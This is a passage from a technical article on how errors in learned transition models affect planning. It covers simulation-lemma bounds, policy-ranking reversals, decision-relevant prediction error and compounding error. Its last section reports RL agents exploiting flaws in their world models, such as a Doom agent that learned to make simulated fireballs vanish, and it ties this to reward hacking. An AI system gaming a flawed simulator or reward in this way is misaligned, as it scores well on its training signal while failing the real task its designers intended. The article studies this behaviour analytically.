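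A turned-off controller learns too little because it hardly acts, whereas these controllers keep changing their gains in response to an error that contains no useful information about them. Rohrs and colleagues call part of their argument heuristic and support it with simulations. Their results concern the algorithms as published, without the safeguards that working systems often had. They advised using such algorithms only where a known stable controller or some other backup could take over. Åström also noted that the standard assumptions in the original stability proofs for one large class of adaptive controllers were so strong that an engineer who could rely on them could have used a fixed robust controller instead.

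Later designs limit how far the gains can drift. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a projection rule that keeps the adaptive parameter within a set boundary. When the parameter reaches the boundary, they can analyse the controller as a linear one. They present this as a solution to the problem of unmodelled dynamics for linear systems that don't change over time and whose states the controller can measure. It therefore doesn't cover the hidden states that made Doyle's example fragile.

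## How large a model error a planner can afford

A 1% error in the believed effect of the heater raised the controller's cost by less than 0.01%. An error of one percentage point in a transition probability can lose a planner a sixth of the achievable value, far more, or nothing. The loss depends mostly on how far ahead rewards matter.

### A machine that never fails in the model

Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step until it fails, and nothing after that. In the agent's model the machine never fails, but the real machine fails with probability 0.01 after each step. At the start, the agent must choose between the machine and a safe option that gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever.

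The model values the machine at 1/(1−γ). Its true value is 1/(1−0.99γ), because each later reward arrives only if the machine has survived.

| γ | Effective horizon | Machine, predicted | Machine, true | Safe option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 9.17 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.25 | 60 | 9.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90.99 | 600 | 509 |

The planner chooses the machine in every row, but the same small error makes this the wrong choice once the effective horizon exceeds about 68 steps.

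An agent could easily acquire such a model. If it watched the machine for 50 steps, it would have a 61% chance of seeing no failure, and a simple tally would then put the failure rate at zero. It would get no evidence against that estimate until the machine failed, which would be too late to save its income from this machine.

### The simulation lemma

Results that bound the error in a policy's value, given a bound on the error in the model, are called simulation lemmas. Kearns and Singh proved the original in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), because they needed to know how often their learning algorithm had to try each action before its estimates were accurate enough to use. Their lemma requires every transition probability in the model to be within a set tolerance of its true value, and that tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of the number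 of states.

Later versions measure the error by the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here δ is the distance in whichever state and action has the worst error. For the machine it is 0.01. If the model has the rewards right and they lie between 0 and 1, the textbook bound, which Luo and colleagues also give, says that no policy's predicted value differs from its true value by more than

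$$\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced this with

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

and proved that no smaller bound is possible. The machine shows why. At γ = 0.99 the first term is its predicted value, 100, and the second is its true value, 50.25, so the actual error of 49.75 equals the bound. Lobel and Parr use essentially the same two-state example in their proof.

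The older bound gives 0.90 at γ = 0.9, close to the actual error of 0.83. But it gives 99 at γ = 0.99, about twice the actual error, and 9,990 at γ = 0.999, where no policy can be worth more than 1,000.

The older bound overshoots because it lets misplaced probability grow without limit. Each step can misplace a further δ, so the bound allows for a total of tδ after t steps, and adding up γᵗ × tδ over all steps gives the formula. With δ = 0.01, that total is 100% after 100 steps and 200% after 200, even though a machine can fail only once. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the probability that both models assign to the same states. Each step preserves at least a share 1−δ of the overlap, so the misplaced probability after t steps is at most 1−(1−δ)ᵗ, which is 63% after 100 steps and 87% after 200.

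With h for the effective horizon, the new bound as a share of the highest possible value is

$$\frac{(h-1)\delta}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

How wrong a prediction can be therefore depends on the product of the model error and the horizon. A model error of 0.01 can make a prediction wrong by about 1% of the maximum when the horizon is two steps, and by half the maximum when the horizon is 101 steps.

A planner can overrate the policy it picks and also underrate the one it should have picked, so its regret can be at most twice the bound. With the machine, regret was 9.75, far below the limit of 99.5, because the planner was right about the safe option, which was not much better than the machine.

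### When a model reverses a ranking

Value errors do no harm if the planner still ranks the policies correctly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define model exploitation by rankings. A model and the true dynamics are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

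where J is a policy's value averaged over the possible starting states. The size of the reversal is the smaller of the two gaps. At γ = 0.99, the model prefers the machine by 40 and reality prefers the safe option by 9.75, so the size is 9.75.

Their running example has three states, of which only the first pays, giving 1 per step. The agent starts in each state with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. Call the two actions "return" and "drift". In reality, returning tends to lead to the paying state and drifting tends to lead to the third state. Always returning is worth 5.70 and always drifting 1.23. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare policies that choose to return with the same probability in every state, under four false models:

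| False model | δ | Largest reversal | Limit from the tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions have the same effects | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| 70% truth, 30% uniform randomness | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Found by random search, example 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Found by random search, example 2 | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The size of a model's error does not reliably predict the size of its reversal. The model with δ = 0.81 has a smaller reversal than the model with δ = 0.64. The δ = 0.64 model ranks all of these policies in reverse order and would lead a planner to drift forever, at a regret of 4.47.

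Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a model "trivial" if every policy has the same value in it, as when both actions have the same effects. Such a model can't reverse a ranking, but it isn't necessarily safe, because the tie could leave the planner drifting forever, as with AIXI's indifference prior. Two models are "equivalent" if they rank every pair of policies the same way. The model blended with uniform randomness is equivalent to the true model on this list of policies, although it gives the policy of always returning a value of 4.85 instead of 5.70.

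### Why rich policy sets always contain a reversal

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that a reversal always exists if the agent's model is neither trivial nor equivalent to the truth, and the agent can adjust its probability of each action in each state independently. A reversal is a pair of policies in which the first has a higher value than the second under one model and a lower value under the other. In the proof, each model has a direction of adjustment that raises a policy's value fastest. If the directions for the agent's model and the true model differ at any policy, the agent can make a small adjustment that raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. The policies before and after that adjustment form a reversed pair.

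This is unavoidable unless the two directions agree at every policy. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the directions agree throughout even a small region, they agree at all policies. The two models then rank all policies the same way, so they are equivalent.

The blended model shows how easily equivalence breaks. Let the agent's choice now depend on the state, and compare two policies:

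| Policy | True value | Value in the blended model |
|---|---|---|
| Return from states 1 and 3, drift from state 2 | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Return from states 1 and 2, and from state 3 5% of the time | 4.37 | 4.04 |

The model reverses the ranking of these two policies, but a competent planner does no worse as a result. Always returning is the best policy both in reality and in the model, so a planner that looks for the best policy never has to choose between the other two.

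The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but not that it is large or that an optimiser will find it. In the first model from the random search, value falls as the agent's probability of returning increases to about 0.3, then rises. A planner that improves its policy in small steps will therefore end up always returning, which is right, if it starts from a probability of 0.5, but always drifting if it starts from 0.2.

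The reversals remain even if the agent is restricted to good policies, because the theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best. But if all the policies are within 0.1 of the best true value, choosing the worse of two lowers the true value by at most 0.1.

The proof doesn't apply to a short list of policies. The pump agent had only two worth comparing, and many of its false models ranked them correctly. A general rule for such lists is harder to find. Bhamidipaty and colleagues based their definition on Joar Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For any finite list of policies, apart from some degenerate cases, there is a false reward function that creates or breaks ties in the true ranking without reversing any pair. A false transition model that does the same may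 not exist. In one counterexample, one policy always earns the maximum, another earns nothing and a third earns an amount in between, so every transition model ranks them identically.

### The safe horizon

Since some reversal is nearly always there, a designer might ask instead how large it can be. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call two models ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε each way. With rewards between 0 and 1, this is impossible as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

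$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this gives (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.91.

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound. If one policy is better by more than ε in the model and the other is better by more than ε in reality, the model's value errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε. At least one error is then larger than ε, which the bound rules out for horizons up to H.

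An example with two machines shows that the limit can't be raised. In the model, machine A never fails and machine B fails with probability 0.01 per step, while in reality the reverse is true. At a horizon of 11 steps, a reliable machine is worth 11 and an unreliable one is worth 11/1.1 = 10. The model therefore overvalues A by exactly 1 and undervalues B by exactly 1, and both errors are larger at any longer horizon.

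In other problems, the same error may not do comparable damage until the horizon is much longer. With the single machine and its safe option, the reversal doesn't reach 1 until the horizon is about 72 steps. If the horizon is longer than H, a serious reversal is possible but not certain.

A simpler sufficient condition is a horizon shorter than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, which is 10 steps in this example. Cutting δ a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, raises H only from 11 to 101, partly because ε stays at 1 while the rewards at stake grow with the horizon. A designer who instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the highest possible value can plan 12 steps ahead with δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 steps ahead with δ = 0.0001.

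The formula requires δ, the worst error over all states and actions, including those the agent rarely or never meets. Luo and colleagues point out that designers can't easily measure or guarantee this. Another version of the lemma uses the average error over the training data, which is easier to estimate. That average barely reflects situations that were seldom reached by the policy that collected the data, so this version adds a second term for how far the new policy departs from the old one.

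### Planning less far ahead than the task requires

A planner can use a lower discount factor than the one the task sets, giving later rewards less weight. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) found that this can improve the result when the agent has estimated its model from little data.

"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" reports an experiment on 1,000 random Markov decision processes with ten states and two actions, in which every policy was scored at a discount factor of 0.99. For each process, the experiment drew many small data sets, of 5 to 50 runs of ten random steps, and planned with the estimated model at eleven different discount factors. The best discount factor for planning averaged somewhere between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose as the data grew. A discount factor of 0.65 corresponds to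 a horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 steps for the 0.99 used in scoring.

Jiang and colleagues describe planning too far ahead with an inaccurate model as a form of overfitting. With a discount factor of zero, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in the transition model can't affect its choice. As the discount factor rises, more policies become optimal under at least one possible transition model. With ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies eventually do, and noise in the data can then make a bad policy look best. Their bound on the planner's loss has one term for short-sightedness, which shrinks as the planning horizon grows, and one for model error, which grows with the horizon and shrinks with more data.

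The same pattern appeared in a planner that had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures at each decision. An intermediate planning depth always did best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Jiang and colleagues chose a discount factor without knowing the true dynamics by holding back part of the data, building a second model from it and testing each plan on that model. This method came close to the best fixed discount factor for every amount of data.

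The random processes probably favour short horizons. Each action moves the agent at random to one of five possible states out of ten, so the effects of a choice soon fade and a short-sighted planner misses little. But a planner that looks only three steps ahead could miss a reward at the end of a long path.

A shorter planning horizon wouldn't have helped with the failing machine either. The false model predicts a reward of 1 from the machine and 0.6 from the safe option at every step, so the machine looks better at any discount factor. If the task's discount factor is 0.99, a planner that uses 0.9 still loses 9.75. Lobel and Parr note that a chance of failure acts like extra discounting, but here that discounting should apply only to the machine. A lower discount factor in planning applies it to both options and leaves their ranking unchanged.

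### Does planning or training cause the compounding?

Researchers who use neural networks as world models tend to distrust long simulated runs. The network takes each state it predicts as its next input, so errors in early predictions carry into later ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the compounding-error problem.

How quickly the mistakes grow depends on the environment. Let L be the most by which one real step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that if each prediction misses by at most ε, and the real and simulated runs use the same actions, then after k steps they are at most

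$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

apart. With a one-step error of 0.01, the limit after 50 steps is 0.1 if L = 0.9, 0.5 if L = 1, and 11.6 if L = 1.1. A room whose temperature drifts back towards its target forgives old prediction errors, while an unstable system amplifies them.

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that planning with a model is to blame for compounding errors. He argues that the simulation lemma shows the error growing only linearly with the horizon, and that almost every method that learns from single transitions does at least as badly. The error of popular model-free methods often grows quadratically with the horizon when they are used to find a policy.

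Luo and colleagues describe the growth in the lemma as quadratic and cite it as the reason some researchers simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. The disagreement is mostly about whether to measure the error in absolute terms or as a share of the highest possible value. The absolute error in the older bound grows with the square of the horizon, but the highest possible value grows in proportion to the horizon, so the error as a share of it grows linearly.

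Jiang's more important point is that the lemma assumes a small total variation distance, which common training methods don't produce. Many networks output a single next state and are trained to minimise its squared distance from the observed one. If the true next position is 2.00 and the network predicts 2.01, the squared error is only 0.0001. But the network assigns probability 1 to a state that doesn't occur, so δ is 1, its maximum, and the lemma guarantees nothing even for a short horizon.

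Minimising squared error can also make a model predict states that never occur. If an object moves one metre left or right with equal probability, the single prediction that minimises squared error is that it stays in the middle. Jiang cites work by Erik Talvitie in which models trained on raw pixels produced images that the real system could never generate, and errors often accumulated badly from there. A model with a small total variation distance from the true dynamics would predict states that can occur most of the time.

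A slightly wrong prediction does little harm if nearby states have similar values in the model. Linear control problems meet this condition, and squared error is also the statistically correct loss for them when the noise is Gaussian. This is consistent with how little small errors affected the heating controller's performance. The condition fails when a small difference in position decides whether a robot stays on a ledge or falls off.

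Some training losses produce a wrong transition model even with unlimited data. One popular method trains a model to predict the rewards that follow a recorded sequence of actions, without checking the states it predicts along the way. In Jiang's counterexample, the agent sees how a coin lands and then bets, winning 1 if it bets on the side showing and 0 otherwise. In the data, it bet at random. The true model tosses its own imaginary coin, which matches the recorded one only half the time, so its average squared error is 1/2. A false model in which the coin always lands on its edge and every bet earns 1/2 has an error of only 1/4, so training selects it. Under that model, betting on the visible side is worth 1/2, when it's actually worth 1. An agent planning with it would take a guaranteed 0.6 instead of playing, and lose 0.4.

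Jiang offers his account as one possible explanation for the bad reputation, and it doesn't imply that long simulated runs are safe with the networks people train in practice. If a network's predictions are nearly always slightly off, the relevant limit is the one that depends on L, which grows exponentially in an unstable environment.

Earlier methods for learning from a fixed data set capped their simulated runs at 5 or 16 steps, but *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) lets runs continue until the model's own uncertainty passes a threshold. The planner has to estimate the value of everything after a run ends, and a longer run gives errors in that estimate less weight. At γ = 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.37 after 100.

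## Two models with equal error and unequal plans

The damage done by errors in a transition model depends on which part of the state the model gets wrong, as well as on the size of the errors. Worst-case bounds assume that every error does the greatest possible damage. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, gave the same planner two models whose total prediction errors differed by less than 1%. The agent reached its goal in 97% of episodes with one model and 37% with the other.

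### The key, the door and the distractors

The agent moves on an 8 × 8 grid that a wall divides in two. It starts at a random place on the west side, fetches a key from another random place there, opens the one door in the wall and walks to a goal on the east side. It earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. The best route takes 11 to 13 steps, and an episode ends after 60 steps.

Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, a flag for whether the agent is carrying the key, and a flag for whether the door is open. The other six affect neither the reward nor the first six. They are a colour that stays fixed for the episode, a bit that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two distractor objects, one that wanders at random and one that jumps to a random place each step.

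At each simulated step, Wang and colleagues' model uses the true dynamics to compute the next state, then adds Gaussian noise, with one standard deviation for the relevant numbers and another for the irrelevant ones. The following step starts from this noisy state, so errors build up.

At every real step the planner simulates all 256 sequences of four moves. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward and the value of its last state. To find that value, it rounds the relevant numbers in the state to the nearest cell or flag setting, then looks the state up in an exact table of optimal values. The agent makes the first move of the highest-scoring sequence, observes the true state and plans again.

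### Decision-relevant prediction error

To measure a model's total error, Wang and colleagues run the model and the environment side by side for ten steps with the same actions. They average the squared differences over the steps and over all 12 numbers. Decision-relevant prediction error (DRPE) is the same average with different weights:

$$\text{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

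Here $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the model's prediction of number j at step t, $s_{t,j}$ is its true value, and H is 10. The weights $w_j$ sum to 1 and are zero for the irrelevant numbers. They can reflect how much the optimal value changes, on average, when only number j changes. This gives the agent's east–west position a weight of 0.29 and the door flag a weight of 0.10. Giving each relevant number a weight of 1/6 ranked the models just as well.

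| Noise on relevant numbers (cells) | Noise on irrelevant numbers | Total error | DRPE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The agent plans as well with the model in the bottom row as with the true dynamics, even though that model has 12 times the total error of the one above it.

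Across 48 noise models, the rank correlation between planning success and total error was −0.32, while the correlation between planning success and DRPE was −0.98. A correlation of −1 would mean that more error always went with less success. When seven neural networks trained on data were added, the correlations over all 55 models were −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE.

Part of this follows from the design. The planner never reads the irrelevant numbers, so noise in them can't change a plan. The 48 models also have only eight levels of relevant noise, and the six models at each level share the same DRPE and success rate. The −0.98 therefore mostly reflects eight points on a falling curve, and the curve's shape is more informative.

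### Errors too small to change a move

Rounding removes any position error of less than half a cell, so one might expect noise to be harmless until it approaches that size. But success began to fall at a noise level of only 0.15 cells. The likely reason is accumulation. If the errors at each step are independent, their standard deviation doubles over four steps, and the chance that a coordinate ends up in the wrong cell is as follows:

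| Noise per step (cells) | Wrong cell after one step | Wrong cell after four steps | Success, planning four steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 1% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 0.1% | 10% | 93% |
| 0.20 | 1% | 21% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 32% | 69% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.35 | 15% | 48% | 37% |

This also fits what Wang and colleagues found when they varied the planning depth between one, two and four moves. Irrelevant noise was harmless at every depth, but relevant noise did more damage the further ahead the agent planned.

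The discount factor is 0.99, so being one step closer to the goal raises the optimal value by only about 1%. This makes the action gap so small that misplacing the agent by one cell can cancel the advantage of a correct move. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) adds an assumption about how often the agent's data contain states with such small gaps.

Noise can also corrupt the flags. With noise of 0.35, a carrying flag that should be 0 has about a 24% chance of reading as 1 after four steps. In roughly 60 of the 256 simulated sequences, the agent would seem to hold a key it never picked up. Those sequences score well, so the first move depends largely on chance. This may be why the agent never fetches the key and times out in a run that Wang and colleagues illustrate.

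### A pickup the network never learned

Wang and colleagues also trained a network on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. When the agent reached the key in simulation, the network predicted a carrying flag of 0.19, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every plan that crossed the wall therefore looked worthless. The agent moved back and forth near the wall for the whole episode and never succeeded.

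Neither average shows the fault. The network's reported errors on the six relevant numbers average about 0.015, less than the DRPE of 0.018 for a noise model that succeeded 97% of the time. Another network, trained on a mixture of random and expert moves, planned competently even though its average error on the carrying flag was slightly larger.

More experience could correct the missing pickup, but this agent never collects that experience, just as the pump agent never ran fast. Training on data with more pickups and door openings would help, and Wang and colleagues got their best network by giving those events extra weight. It succeeded in 79% of episodes, compared with 75% for ordinary training on the same data, but the difference is well within the standard errors.

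DRPE did not correctly rank the seven learned networks by success. The network trained on only the relevant numbers had the lowest DRPE, 0.011, but succeeded in only 4% of episodes because its simulated runs drifted into states unlike its training data. Learned networks also tend to repeat the same error from step to step. When the planner used their predictions without added noise, the agent moved in cycles.

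### One faulty belief about a colour

In a second task on the same grid, the fixed colour decides which of two squares is the goal. The other square ends the episode with a reward of −1. Wang and colleagues compared two models with equal amounts of noise, one with noise on the colour (total error 0.310) and one with noise on the flipping bit (total error 0.333). In the original task, the agent succeeded 97% of the time with either model. In the second task, it still succeeded 97% of the time with noise on the flipping bit, but only 82% with noise on the colour.

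Of 240 episodes with the colour model, 197 succeeded, 35 ended in the hazard and 8 timed out. In one of the timed-out runs, the agent circled without committing to either square.

The agent observes the true colour before every move, but the simulation corrupts it again. At the noise level used, a simulated colour has about a 27% chance of being wrong after one step. A mistake far from both squares wastes a few moves and can be reversed at the next step, but one beside the hazard can end the episode. The same fault can go unnoticed, make the agent move erratically or lead it into the hazard, depending on when the wrong readings occur.

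The evidence for erratic movement is weak. The agent also failed in about 3% of episodes with harmless noise, a rate that would give about seven failures in 240 episodes. In the original task, it could fail only by running out of time. Most of the eight timeouts may therefore have been unrelated to the colour.

### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory behind these results. A Bellman update applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once to a value function. Here, the update averages over a policy's actions instead of taking the best one. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of value functions if they produce the same update for every pair of a policy and a value function from those sets.

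Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability, while the model predicts that it always leads to a third state worth 5. The total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions is 1, the largest possible, but the expected value is 5 under both, so the planner loses nothing. If a new task raises only the third state's value, to 8, the model's estimate of the action's value is 3 too high.

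The more policies and value functions a model must give correct updates for, the fewer wrong models are equivalent to the true one. With ten states and two actions, a transition table has 180 free parameters. Requiring correct updates for both actions and five independent value functions leaves at most 100 free, and requiring them for ten independent value functions leaves only the true table. The second gridworld task added value functions that depend on the colour, so the model with a noisy colour was no longer equivalent to the true one.

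Designers usually train a model to make the observed next states as likely as possible. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because a model with limited capacity has to trade off accuracy across everything it predicts. In their experiments on two small games and a pole-balancing task, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained for likelihood, especially when capacity was most limited.

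They interpret MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model, as an application of the principle. But a model fitted to certain policies may be poor for others. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model generalises badly to policies it hasn't seen, which limits how far planning can improve on its current policy. MuZero partly avoids the problem by steering its search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) also shows that losses of this family, as normally used, don't always recover the correct model and value function.

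### Knowing in advance what matters

Wang and colleagues knew which numbers were relevant because they had built the world. When they tried to estimate relevance from data, 39% to 42% of the weight went to irrelevant numbers, and the resulting DRPE predicted success no better than total error did. In the original task, a single mistake, counting the fixed colour as relevant, weakened the correlation over the 48 noise models from −0.98 to −0.45.

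Leaving out relevant numbers did no harm, even when only the carrying flag remained. This result is reassuring only for these models, because the noise affected all six relevant numbers in fixed proportion, so any one of them could stand in for the rest. For the same reason, the experiment can't show which of the six caused the failures. The two flags contribute about 96% of the DRPE at the highest noise level, because noise of 0.35 is large for a flag that runs from 0 to 1 but small for a position on a grid eight cells wide.

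The planner also had the advantage of an exact value table, which few real agents have. The model only had to predict four moves correctly, and the table supplied the value of everything after that. A learned value function might depend on the distractors, and then errors about them could change the agent's plans. Wang and colleagues accept this and suggest counting every feature the planner reads as relevant.

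### Prediction loss and control in larger models

Outside the gridworld, too, a model can predict better without supporting better decisions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They took a network that had learned to balance a pole on a cart and altered only its last layer, searching for changes that reduced the controller's reward without making the observed data less likely under the model. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. Because they searched for a bad case on purpose, the result shows that the mismatch is possible but not how common it is.

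Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, studied ordinary training of a network that predicts a compressed representation of the next image. A planner uses the network to push a block to a target. The first round of further training cut the one-step error by 32% and raised success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The error kept falling over the next four rounds, but across 15 saved versions of the network, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. On a navigation task in two rooms, a 93% cut in error brought no measurable gain. Their tests couldn't detect differences smaller than about four to seven percentage points, so they may have missed a small benefit.

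Whether a more accurate model plans better can also depend on the distance to the goal. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three versions of the same kind of network on the two-room task. For nearby goals, success rose with one-step accuracy. For distant goals, the least accurate version succeeded 80% of the time, and the other two succeeded 14% and 26% of the time. Each result comes from a single training seed.

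In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which errors matter without labelling parts of the state in advance. They compared 300 possible action sequences from each starting point and split the model's error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that differed between them. The common part shifts every prediction the same way, so it often leaves the ranking of the sequences unchanged. It was the larger part in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the part that differed improved the choice of sequences more than correcting only the common part.

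In a separate test with another model, where the agent carried out the chosen actions, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks. Min and colleagues also trained networks to predict the differences between actions more accurately. Some networks did, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the agents then planned better.

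## Neural world models whose errors the agent exploits

In the gridworld tests, most of the errors were random noise, and the planner compared only 256 sequences of moves at a time. Training a policy inside a learned simulator involves a much longer search, which can settle on behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reported an early case, in which an agent learned to make fireballs disappear in a simulated copy of the video game Doom.

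### A Doom player trained in a simulator

In the game's Take Cover scenario, monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player dodges left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the game so far, learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and the chance that the player dies. The controller that chose the actions had only 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm tested 64 controllers per generation in 16 simulated games each and moved the next generation towards the best ones. The controller never played the real game during training.

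In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements put it out. Such tricks were easier to find because the controller could read the recurrent network's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internals.

The simulator also rounded the chance of death in each frame to zero or one. According to Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a second account of the same work, the simulated player died only if the network predicted a chance of death above 50% for that frame. A player with a 40% chance of death in every frame would therefore never die. Ha and Schmidhuber chose this cut-off because it was more stable than random sampling, and they don't report that the controller exploited it.

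### What the temperature setting did

The recurrent network represents the next frame as a mixture of five bell curves, so "the monster fires" and "the monster waits" can be separate outcomes. A temperature setting, τ, controls how randomly the simulator samples from the mixture. In the usual form of this technique, the program raises each outcome's weight to the power 1/τ, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and narrows or widens each curve.

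If the network gave firing a 1% chance at each step, the simulator would produce about 21 fireballs in a full game of 2,100 steps at τ = 1, and 38 at τ = 1.15. At τ = 0.5 it would produce about one every five games, and at τ = 0.1 practically none, because a low temperature turns a moderate probability into an extreme one.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

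| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 820.

At τ = 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. If every policy survives, training can't favour good dodging over bad, and the resulting controller is more or less arbitrary. The low real score therefore comes from uninformative training rather than a trick the agent learned. The simulation is close to what Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a trivial model. Ha and Schmidhuber describe the resulting policy as worse than random, but the gap of 17 steps is small compared with the variation between games.

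The score at τ = 1 is better evidence of exploitation. The agent had clearly learned to dodge, but it still scored 277 steps higher in the simulator than in the real game. A trick that depends on an exact sequence of predicted frames works every time in a nearly deterministic simulator, but randomness makes it unreliable. At τ = 1.15 the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the agent scored higher in the real game than in training. At τ = 1.30 the agent learned a less risky strategy with a lower average score.

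With the right temperature, an agent trained only in simulation comfortably solved the real task, even though the simulator couldn't keep track of the number of monsters. But τ = 0.1 would have looked best from the simulated scores alone, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the right temperature.

### How a search finds the errors

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that exploits its world model's errors as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". The agent can exploit these errors without looking for them, just by choosing the option with the highest predicted value.

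Suppose a planner compares 100 policies. Ninety of them resemble the recorded data. Each is really worth 10, and the model's predictions for them have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other ten are unfamiliar. Each is really worth 8, and the errors have a standard deviation of 3. The errors average zero in both groups. The highest prediction is typically about 11.2 among the familiar policies and about 12.6 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner will therefore usually pick an unfamiliar policy, with a predicted value above 12 and a real value of 8.

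Training repeats this selection many times. The model is less accurate in states where data are sparse, and the search favours policies whose returns the model overestimates, which tend to lead to those states. The updated policy then spends more of its simulated time there, and the next round of search starts from those states.

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on data from one policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, but it rose more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

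A flawed model can also produce states that have no correct reward. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives an example from a simple shooting game, where hitting the middle of a target earns 20 points and hitting it elsewhere earns 10. The model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the image around it. For some pixels the patch is too small to include the approaching bullet, so the model draws a malformed explosion. This image never appears in the real game, so a reward function that is correct on every real state could still give it any value.

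To fix this, Talvitie runs the model and the real game side by side with the same actions, and trains the reward function to assign each simulated image the reward that the real game gave at that step. The agent then treats the malformed explosion as a hit. In his experiments this greatly improved planning with flawed models, although his guarantee covers only deterministic environments and simulated runs whose actions don't depend on the state.

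### Visiting the error, or never visiting it

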